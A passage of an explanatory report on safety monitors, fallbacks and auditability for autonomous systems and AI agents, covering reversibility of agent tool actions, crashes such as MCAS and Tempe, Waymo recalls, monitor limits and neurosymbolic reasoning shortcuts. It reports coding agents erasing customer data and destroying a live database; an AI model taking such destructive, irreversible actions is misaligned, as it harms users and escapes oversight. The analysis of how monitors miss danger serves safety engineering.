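Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent's user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. These conditions are hard to meet. In a registry of 536 tools that agents can use, they placed 203 above the lowest class, which covers actions such as reading data. They labelled only 31 of the 203 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the highest class, which includes messages to outsiders. Even 31 may be too high. When one of the two reviewed a sample that included all 31, with help from AI, only 2 of the 148 tools that received a rating were labelled exactly reversible.

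Finally, the system can escalate by asking a person to decide. A database engineer could work out where each order is and repair the orders individually. But an engineer called at 2:30 in the morning, like the copilots, faces an unfamiliar situation with little time. A company with many agents may also get too many requests, as with the robotaxis. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent tasks and found an average of 1.57 approval requests per task. At one minute per request, 1,000 such tasks would require about 26 hours of human attention.

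Escalation also has to come before the damage. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes an April 2026 report by the founder of PocketOS that a coding agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. Nobody could have read an alert and intervened in that time. Backups are not always enough either. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data.

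### Building a fallback in advance

Engineers can often create a safe state for software that lacks one. For example, they can copy a database before they change it, an option they don't have with an aircraft in flight.

One method is staging, in which the agent builds the new layout in a separate copy while the shop continues to use the old one. If the monitor flags a problem, the system deletes the copy without affecting customers. The shop switches over only when the copy has passed its checks. This requires roughly twice the storage, and the system must add new orders to the copy as they arrive. Staging also works for actions outside the database. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that holding external actions in a buffer until they are validated reduced irreversible mistakes. The buffer delays those actions, which matters much more for a fraud alert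 than for a newsletter.

Engineers can also divide the migration into reversible steps. The agent might add the new columns, copy the records in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and delete the old columns only after a week of normal operation. If the shop's software works with both layouts throughout, the agent can stop after any batch without harming anyone, much as a vehicle in the safe set can always brake. This requires more code, since engineers have to write and test an undo for each step and keep the two layouts consistent.

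Some systems undo an agent's actions automatically. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS, which keeps a stack of executed actions for an "undo agent" to reverse. Compensation is weaker than reversal. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but not the time they spent without it. Undoing also has to cover everything the agent changed. *Planarian* (2026) argues that local files, remote services and the agent's own context must stay consistent with one another, and that saving and restoring them must not slow the agent down much.

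Even the agent's context can be hard to reset. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats it as always reversible, since a program can cut off the later text. However, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that servers sometimes kept a model's intermediate calculations from an abandoned attempt. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the text had been removed.

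Time limits prevent a half-finished task from waiting forever. A database can group commands into a transaction, which takes effect only if all of them succeed. If the agent doesn't finish a batch within, say, a minute, the database cancels it and only that batch has to start again. A limit that is too short will cancel legitimate work, while a long one may lock records that customers need. Escalation can have a time limit too. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the system deletes the staged copy, which works only because deleting it is safe. Waymo's cars had no such safe default at a dark intersection and waited for an answer.

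These methods are still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing external effects such as payments were rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) recommends requiring human approval before actions that cannot be undone. In the migration, these might include emailing customers their new account numbers and deleting the old columns. If the agent leaves them until the end, the engineer can review them together during working hours, while the shop runs normally on the new layout.

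## What if the monitor is given wrong or incomplete information?

A monitor can fail even when a good fallback is ready to take over. In the wall example, the monitor used the right formula, but the vehicle still crashed when its sensors placed it half a metre farther from the wall than it was. A contract can state how accurate such readings must be, but it can't ensure that the sensors meet that requirement.

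### A contract for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car's monitor gets the distance to the nearest pedestrian from a detector that consists of a camera and a neural network. A contract for the detector might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumed conditions | Daylight or working headlights, a clean lens, and a pedestrian who is at least 1 metre tall, at least half visible and within 60 metres |
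| Guarantee | The detector reports every such pedestrian, and the distance it reports is off by at most 2 metres |
| When unsure | The detector reports "unknown", along with the distance up to which it can still confirm that the road is clear |

The car is travelling at 16 metres per second (about 36 miles an hour) and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 16 metres to stop. The monitor subtracts the possible error of 2 metres from every reported distance and brakes when the result falls to 16, which means at a reported distance of 18 metres. If the contract holds, the pedestrian is then between 16 and 20 metres away, and the car stops in time. (This ignores the short delay before the brakes act.)

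Now a lorry sprays dirty water on the lens, and the detector overestimates distances by 6 metres. When it reports 18 metres, the pedestrian is 12 metres away. The monitor subtracts 2 metres, gets 16 and brakes fully, as its specification requires. The car is still moving at 8 metres per second when it hits the pedestrian. If the detector had missed the pedestrian altogether, the monitor would not have braked at all.

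The last row of the contract is meant for such cases. If the detector reported "unknown" and could confirm only 12 metres of clear road, the monitor would keep the car below about 14 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance. But something has to detect the dirty lens first. Engineers can write a test for dirt, but testing for a kind of scene that is new to the network is much harder. A detector that reports "unknown" too readily also slows the car unnecessarily, which gives its designers a reason to set the threshold for that report too high.

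### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that worked much like a monitor with a fallback, although its official purpose was to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) became too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

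On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one read about 15 degrees. That crash killed 157 people.

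In both crashes, MCAS worked as specified. It was designed to accept one sensor's reading as true, without comparing it with the aircraft's second sensor. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds. It therefore relied on a startled crew to step in, which was also why Air France 447's fallback was so weak.

The revised software, which the FAA approved in 2020, compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Both crashes involved far larger differences. MCAS also now activates only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which is wrong, so the fix depends on the aircraft being safe to fly without MCAS.

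### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

A computer with three sensors can overrule a faulty one when the other two agree. The Airbus A330 has three, yet in October 2008 one faulty unit made a Qantas A330 dive twice over the Indian Ocean. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained how in its 2011 final report.

Three identical units processed the aircraft's air data. One began to send short bursts of false values, probably because it sometimes attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, so an altitude could reach the flight computers as an angle of attack. The computers normally used the average of two angle-of-attack values and compared each with the median of all three. If a value was too far from the median, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the value stayed wrong for more than a second, they stopped using that source for the rest of the flight.

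This procedure could handle a single spike or a sensor that failed permanently. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it. When this happened, they responded to a dangerously high angle of attack that didn't exist and pitched the aircraft nose-down to 8.4 degrees. It dropped 650 feet before the crew recovered it, and a smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, many because they hit the ceiling.

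The voting procedure therefore had its own unwritten contract, which required false readings to be either brief and isolated or long-lasting. According to the investigators, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the weakness led to a dive, so ordinary flight testing had almost no chance of finding the weakness.

### Changing labels in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had interpreted her.

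| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
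| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a newly found object, so it had no history from which to calculate that she was crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians outside crossings, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

Uber's self-driving system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait another second before responding. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. The person meant to supervise the car had been looking away from the road.

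At 44 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The software had more than 5 seconds, and for most of that time it had useful information about her position, but the interface passed that information on in a form that depended on an unstable label. A contract could have required the tracker to keep an object's path when its label changed, and to report "unknown object, moving towards the lane" when the label was in doubt. Even a stable label would be misleading if a network had learned the wrong meaning for it, but that is a separate problem.

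Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and removed the one-second delay.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in June and updated it in July. The report covers 3,871 vehicles and describes six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

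According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first cause is a case of missing information. In the second, a car might have had the right information and still made the wrong choice, so a better sensor alone would not have helped. The filing doesn't break down the events by cause.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one.

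These measures weren't enough. A second recall involved 4,488 vehicles, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to official documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury. Waymo had released an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. In the 9 November incidents, the cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

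California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits. Before lifting the restriction, the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo has stopped passenger trips on freeways in all its markets but still tests there with specialists behind the wheel.

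On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as an example of information that large models can take in and narrow modules would leave out. Giving a model access to such information evidently doesn't ensure that the car acts on it.

The June filing doesn't mention the separate layer that checks Waymo's trajectories, so it is unclear from the filing whether that layer lacked information about the closures, had no rule about them or failed in some other way.

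### When two situations look alike

Better engineering might have prevented all of these failures, but even a perfectly programmed monitor would still face part of the problem. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that depends only on the evidence the monitor receives.

Imagine two situations on a road with low sun ahead. In one the road is empty, and in the other a pedestrian is standing in the glare. Driving on is safe in the first and dangerous in the second. Three quantities matter:

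- The missed-danger rate, α, is how often the monitor approves something unsafe when the pedestrian is there.
- The refusal rate, β, is how often it refuses to let the car drive on when the road is empty.
- The distinguishability, δ, measures how different the evidence is in the two situations. It is 0 if the evidence looks identical and 1 if a perfect test could always separate them.

The theorem states that

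α + β + δ ≥ 1.

When the pedestrian is there, the monitor approves driving on with probability at most α. Distinguishability, δ, is the most that the probability of any test result can differ between the two situations, and the monitor's approval is one such result. On the empty road, the monitor therefore approves driving on with probability at most α + δ. Otherwise it refuses, so the probability of refusal there, β, is at least 1 − α − δ.

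Suppose engineers will accept a missed-danger rate of 0.01. The table shows the lowest possible refusal rate.

| Distinguishability | Lowest refusal rate on an empty road |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 89% |
| 0.50 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 9% |

With a distinguishability of 0.10, the best possible guesser would be right only 55% of the time if both situations were equally likely. At that level, the monitor must refuse a safe action at least 89% of the time, whether it is a verified program, a neural network or a person looking at the same evidence.

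Waiting for more evidence helps, but often slowly. Wan and colleagues show that, for a common model of sensor noise, distinguishability grows no faster than the square root of the number of observations. If the two situations differ by a tenth of the noise level in each camera frame, one frame gives a distinguishability of at most 0.05, and 100 frames give at most 0.5. At ten frames a second, collecting 100 frames takes 10 seconds, and the car in the earlier example travels 160 metres in that time. The model also assumes that the noise in each frame is independent, but dirt on a lens distorts every frame in the same way, so extra frames may add almost no information.

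Control theorists had known for decades that a controller can't respond differently to situations that look identical to it. Wan and colleagues credit that work and add the trade-off for situations that look only partly alike. Their other main theorem, on when a guarantee still holds after the proposer changes, assumes a monitor that rarely misses danger, and the limit determines when such a monitor can also be useful.

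The limit helps explain MCAS. With a single sensor, a wing at a dangerously high angle and a sensor stuck at a high value can produce the same reading. MCAS had to push the nose down in the first situation and do nothing in the second, and no improvement to its formula could have distinguished them.

### Ways around the limit

The theorem rules out a monitor that settles the ambiguity while the system is running, rarely misses danger and rarely refuses safe actions. It doesn't imply that a system with imperfect sensors must be unsafe. Wan and colleagues describe three alternatives to such a monitor.

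Engineers can exclude the dangerous situation in advance. A car on a fenced track doesn't need to distinguish an empty road from one with a hidden pedestrian, as long as the fence holds. Similarly, Waymo's interim remedy for the second recall keeps its cars off freeways, so they can't mistake a closed freeway lane for an open one. It also means that nobody can take a driverless ride on a freeway.

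Alternatively, the monitor can permit only actions that are safe in both situations. In the glare, the car could drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can confirm is clear. Waymo's June update similarly made cars slow down for possible construction zones. But sometimes no action is safe in both situations. On a freeway, a car that slows sharply for a construction zone that isn't there may get hit from behind.

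If no proposed action is safe in both situations, the monitor must use the fallback. The fallback must also be safe in both, and on Qantas Flight 72 it was not. Pushing the nose down is the right response when a wing is about to stall, but the aircraft was flying normally, and the sudden descent injured people on board.

These alternatives cover every option only if designers insist on safety in the worst case. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that designers can also accept a small, stated risk, and road traffic depends on accepting such a risk.

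### Adding a different kind of sensor

Another sensor can make the two situations easier to distinguish. Suppose a camera and a radar each have a distinguishability of 0.5 for the pedestrian in the glare. If their errors are independent, their combined distinguishability is at most 0.75. With a missed-danger rate of 0.01, the lowest possible refusal rate then falls from 49% to 24%. If both sensors fail for the same reason, the second may add nothing.

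The Tempe investigation provides some evidence that a separate check can help. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with those functions active, varying the pedestrian's movements slightly. The car avoided the collision in 17 simulations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, and only in simulation, but this much simpler system with its own sensing would probably have prevented the death.

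Uber turned it off partly to avoid interference between the two systems. Interference was a real problem, because two systems that can both brake need a rule for which one takes priority, and radars on the same frequency can interfere with each other.

### Honest error bounds

The monitor can also take uncertainty into account. The perception system reports a range of possible states, and the monitor permits only actions that are safe in all of them. A narrower range lets it permit more actions. If the pedestrian detector's stated error bound had been 6 metres instead of 2, the monitor would have braked at a reported distance of 22 metres, and the car would have stopped even with the dirty lens. With a clean lens, the wider bound would have made the car brake 4 metres earlier than necessary. Poor sensing then reduces performance rather than safety, provided that the stated bound is true.

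Wan and colleagues point out two ways such bounds often mislead. One is when separate bounds are treated as a single bound. If a monitor uses 13 quantities and each has a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges contain their true values only about 51% of the time when the errors are independent. Making each range about 50% wider brings the figure for all 13 together back to 95%.

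The other mistake is to forget how often the monitor acts. At ten frames a second, a bound that holds for 99.9% of frames fails once every 100 seconds on average. A monitor needs a bound that holds for the whole trip with high probability, which is a much stricter requirement.

If the monitor's calculation is exact, all the statistical risk at runtime lies in the perception bound, so engineers know to focus there. But for a neural network, that bound comes from test data and holds only if road conditions resemble those in the tests.

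### Perception Simplex

A simpler detector can give a bound that doesn't depend on training data. Perception Simplex, a design from 2024, applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of control. A learned system handles perception and driving, while a separate safety layer uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm to check only whether something is in the way. Because this layer doesn't identify the object, changing labels like those in Tempe would not affect it.

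Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain the bound and extend the design. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. As an illustration, take *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres. An obstacle half a metre tall is then certain to be detected within 30 metres, and one 30 centimetres tall only within 10 metres. With braking of 8 m/s² and no delay, a car can travel at up to about 22 metres per second and still stop for the taller obstacle, but at only about 13 for the shorter one. The contract for perception thus becomes a speed limit that a program can enforce.

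In Perception Simplex, the safety layer stops the car if the learned system misses an obstacle that matters. The design is very cautious because it has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for an object beside the road.

Synergistic Simplex, from a team that includes Lui Sha, who co-invented the original Simplex, adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned planner. First, the safety layer can send the planner information about the obstacle and request a new plan. It checks the new plan too, and brakes if it is still unsafe. This can't weaken the guarantee, because no plan is carried out without passing the check.

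Second, the safety layer can use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified component from relying on unverified information. The original guarantee covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate preserves this guarantee, as long as lane detection and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. The guarantee would no longer hold if the safety layer used an earlier processing stage that feeds the learned obstacle detector, since one error there could cause both the detector and its check to fail.

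Outside the guarantee, the extra link adds some risk. Suppose a lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing a dangerous plan, and an unchecked missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing one. Suppose also that a lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. If both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, the chance of a dangerous plan is 60% for the learned system alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 40% with Synergistic Simplex.

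Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in a driving simulator, running each combination ten times. To simulate the learned driver failing to notice a parked obstacle, they replayed the commands it had given on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
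| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Using the lanes removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safe design completed the route, because the test ended when the car stopped. The learned driver in this simulator couldn't accept requests for a new plan, so Bansal and colleagues tested that link separately with another planner. That planner changed lanes early enough to complete 29 of 39 routes. Nobody has yet tested both links in one car.

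The guarantee also holds only under fairly narrow conditions. The sensors must work, and obstacles must be standing still or moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing from the side, as in Tempe. The lidar layer might well have detected Herzberg and stopped the car, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Bansal and colleagues also assume correct lane detection in their experiments, which they justify by comparing it to assuming that the brakes work. The comparison seems too generous, because engineers can test brakes thoroughly, while the lane boundaries in the experiment came from the same end-to-end network as the obstacle detections. The proof treats the two outputs as independent because neither feeds into the other, but dirt on a shared sensor or an unfamiliar scene could corrupt both. In a construction zone, cones may also move the lane away from its painted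 lines. If the safety layer then mistakes an obstacle in the car's path for one in the next lane, it will release the throttle when it should brake.

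## Does a symbolic interface let people audit the system?

Investigators could explain the Tempe crash partly because Uber's software had assigned Elaine Herzberg a readable label and a predicted path at each moment. A list of embeddings would have been much harder to interpret. A large part of the appeal of a symbolic interface is that it routinely creates this kind of readable record.

To rely on the record, an auditor needs a log of what crossed the interface and when. Each symbol needs a defined meaning; the definition of "pedestrian", for example, should settle whether it includes someone pushing a bicycle. Each value needs a recorded source, such as the sensor, network version and rule version that produced it. The auditor also needs some assurance that nothing else crossed the interface and affected the decision.

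A complete log can still be false, and even an accurate log may be unusable. If a network detects a red light that isn't there, the log may be complete and easy to read but false. If engineers store every embedding, the log is complete but nobody can read it.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that current standards mostly check whether a company has procedures for managing risk and don't cover individual decisions. They want explanations to come from the computation that produced the decision. Common tools such as LIME and SHAP instead explain a network's decision afterwards with a simpler approximation, which may not match what the network did.

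### Contracts at the seams

In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) propose building such records into the connections between components, which they call symbolic seams. Data crossing a seam must have declared fields and permitted values. The seam checks the data against a numbered version of the rules and stores the result with the evidence. Engineers should then be able to change a component and recheck only that component and its neighbouring seams.

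One example is an office assistant that starts company workflows. Suppose it turns emails into purchase orders, and version 12 of its rules requires a manager's approval above €5,000. When the company lowers the limit to €2,000, engineers write version 13 and test it on stored orders. An order for €3,000 should now wait for approval. Nobody has to retrain the language model, and engineers can go back to version 12 if the new rule causes trouble.

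Schuler and colleagues did not build or test such a system, so the case for local checking rests on argument. They acknowledge that a seam lets people check the declared interface but doesn't guarantee the reasoning that follows it. They also list keeping the stored trace faithful to the actual decision process as an open problem.

*Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* is Schuler's plan for a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. It proposes a four-part contract for each interface between components: a data format, a versioned set of rules and assumptions, a runtime monitor and a decision trace. The data can include a confidence score, a timestamp and the model version. The rules can state how fresh the data must be and who is responsible for what. If the monitor finds a violation, it triggers a fallback.

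The plan includes tests on a simulated perception system and an office assistant. Schuler plans to compare the contracts with ordinary data formats and hand-written checks, and to count the errors that local rechecking misses. That count will be the most useful result, but Schuler has not yet implemented the tool or run the tests.

Schuler also warns that a new model can keep the same output format and still make different errors. Suppose an old detector misses 9 of 9,000 pedestrians by day and 1 of 1,000 at night. Its replacement misses none by day and 5 at night. Total misses have halved, but the night-time miss rate is five times as high. Every field still has the right type, so the new detector would pass a format check. Engineers would need new statistical evidence, and possibly a test of the whole car.

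Engineers can read the old and new versions of a rule and calculate where they differ, which makes changing a rule look safer. But that calculation depends on the symbols meaning what their names suggest.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and may otherwise go. A network estimates the probability of each symbol, "pedestrian" and "red light", from each camera image, and the rule turns the two estimates into a decision. If the network outputs 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.9 for a red light, and the system treats the two as independent, the probability that the car should stop is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

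Engineers often train such a system only on the final answers, because labelling every symbol in every image is expensive. The network then learns whatever symbols make the rule produce the right answer. If the rule is to stop for both pedestrians and red lights, a network that swaps the labels for the two still gets a perfect score.

Problems arise when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

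| Actual scene | Symbols the network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops, correctly | Goes, and may hit the pedestrian |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops, correctly | Stops needlessly |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |

The new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem. Replaying the old logs wouldn't reveal it either, because they contain the swapped symbols. Engineers could even prove that the ambulance always stops when the network outputs the pedestrian symbol, but the proof wouldn't protect a pedestrian the network mislabels.

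*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" for this. The paper shows that a reasoning shortcut can arise in any design trained for correct final answers, as long as the rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong symbols.

When a network has swapped symbols, its log can meet the requirement that an explanation reflect the actual computation and still be wrong about the street. For example, the car may have stopped because the "red light" symbol was on, as the log shows, even though there was no red light.

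### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a way to count the possible shortcuts. Let *g* be the true combination of symbols in a scene, α(*g*) the combination the network reports, and β the rule that turns symbols into a decision. The network gets every training answer right if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

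The count includes every mapping α that satisfies this condition, minus the correct one.

The car can face four possible scenes. The network must report the empty road correctly, because no other report lets the car go. But it can report each of the other three scenes as any of the three combinations that make the car stop. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. More images of the same four scenes would not remove any of these shortcuts.

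Training on the ambulance's decisions as well would leave only 3 shortcuts, because the network would then have to distinguish a red light alone from any scene with a pedestrian. All three get the traffic light wrong only when a pedestrian is present, so neither vehicle would make a wrong decision. They could still lead to wrong decisions under a third rule.

Another remedy is to make each symbol depend only on the object it describes. If the pedestrian symbol can respond only to pedestrians and the other only to traffic lights, no shortcuts remain in this example. But engineers need a reliable way to separate the objects in a street scene to enforce this, which is itself a perception problem.

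Counting shortcuts gets difficult for larger systems. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can do this quickly in every case. Finding the smallest repair to the rules is NP-hard, so the same limit applies. Engineers can still check small rule sets exactly and estimate the number of shortcuts in some larger ones.

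### Shortcuts in experiments

Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic designs in 2023. In one task, a network saw two handwritten digits and learned only from their sum. Depending on the design, 83% to 100% of the models that got nearly all the sums right had learned a shortcut, even though the training data covered every combination of digits. When the network had to process each digit separately, none did.

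Processing the digits separately did not ensure that the designs identified them correctly when the training data left out most combinations. In a version with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, two of the designs scored 98 or more out of 100 on the sums, but none scored above 0.3 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed items and false reports.) In another small task, a design scored 0 on the digits when trained only on addition, and 99.8 when trained on addition and multiplication together.

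The most relevant test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. A network output 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether the road was clear, and fixed rules derived four possible actions from them. The last row of the table shows an existing design without fixed rules.

| Training method | Score on actions | Score on symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a penalty for using too few symbol values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
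| Actions and labelled symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Labelled symbols only, then fixed rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Labelled symbols plus extra unlabelled values | 70.8 | 62.1 |

A developer who looked only at the actions would choose one of the first two methods, which have the least accurate symbols. Labelling the symbols raised their score by 21 points and lowered the score on actions by about 3. That trade-off seems reasonable if people will rely on the log. But with a score of about 60, many entries would still be wrong, and some of the labels in the dataset were poor.

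### Labelling a few examples

Labels can rule out every shortcut, but in the worst case engineers would have to label every possible combination of symbols. With 21 yes-or-no symbols, that means about 2.1 million combinations. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make better use of a small number of labels.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) ties each symbol to labelled examples. The network turns each image into an embedding, and a symbol's prototype is the average embedding of its labelled examples. A new image gets the symbol whose prototype is closest to its embedding. During training, the network must satisfy the rules while keeping its symbols tied to these examples.

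Giving one design a single labelled image per symbol raised its score on symbols from 4% to 96% on the digits and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The method depends on having an example of every symbol, though. On the shapes task, the score fell to 65% when one symbol had no labelled example and to 42% when two had none.

On the real driving scenes, 126 labelled images raised the score only from 8% to 16%, and results varied widely between runs. These scores aren't comparable with those from the 2023 experiments, which used a different baseline. The network merged fewer different situations into the same symbols, but a log with a score of 16% would still be of little use to an auditor. Prototypes work best when examples of a symbol look alike, and handwritten 4s look more alike than obstacles on a road do.

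*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), a broader review of remedies, found none that had prevented all shortcuts on these driving scenes. Many less demanding remedies had never been tested on them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes rules and constraints together in one matrix and finds that such choices about how to connect the rules to the network are critical to reducing shortcuts.

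Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply and have probably already learned to distinguish many everyday objects. But they get some basic visual concepts wrong, so their labels can add errors. Language models have a related problem, which the review calls symbol hallucination. A model that invents its own symbols and writes a program to use them may get accurate answers even though the symbols don't match anything real.

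### Expressing doubt about symbols

If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they may still be able to make the network assign low confidence to the affected symbols. An auditor could then see which symbols to distrust. Ordinary neurosymbolic designs tend to assign high confidence to symbols even when they are wrong.

Part of the reason is that many designs treat the symbols as independent. Suppose a network has enough information to determine that the car should stop, but not whether the cause is a pedestrian or a red light. Ideally, it would give each explanation a probability of 0.5. But if the symbols are treated as independent, the chance that neither is present is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a rule that stops the car for either one gives a stop probability of only 0.75. Training penalises that answer and pushes the network towards a single explanation, which may be wrong.

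Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, avoid this by training several networks in a way that favors different shortcuts. One network might always report a red light and another always a pedestrian. Both symbols make the car stop, so averaging the networks still gives the right decision with certainty. But the averaged log contains 0.5 for each symbol, which correctly shows that both are doubtful. If all the networks agree about green lights, the entry for green lights stays confident.

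The method made three existing designs less overconfident on four datasets, including the driving scenes. According to the 2025 review, 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice, and a newer method gets similar or better results with a single network. People can also use the uncertainty estimates to find the least certain symbols and label those first.

Agreement between networks doesn't prove that a symbol is right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. Knowing that a symbol is doubtful also doesn't correct it, so the ambulance would still need a rule for what to do when it can't tell a pedestrian from a red light, and the safe rule is to stop.

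### Information that the log leaves out

Even a symbol with the right meaning can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a network outputs 0.81 for a pedestrian who is about to step into the road and 0.83 for one who is standing still. An auditor would read both as "probably a pedestrian", but a learned planner could use the difference to decide whether to brake.

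Symbols expressed as probabilities have plenty of capacity for such signals. A yes-or-no symbol can carry at most 1 bit of information, while a probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. For 21 symbols, the maximum rises from 21 bits to about 140.

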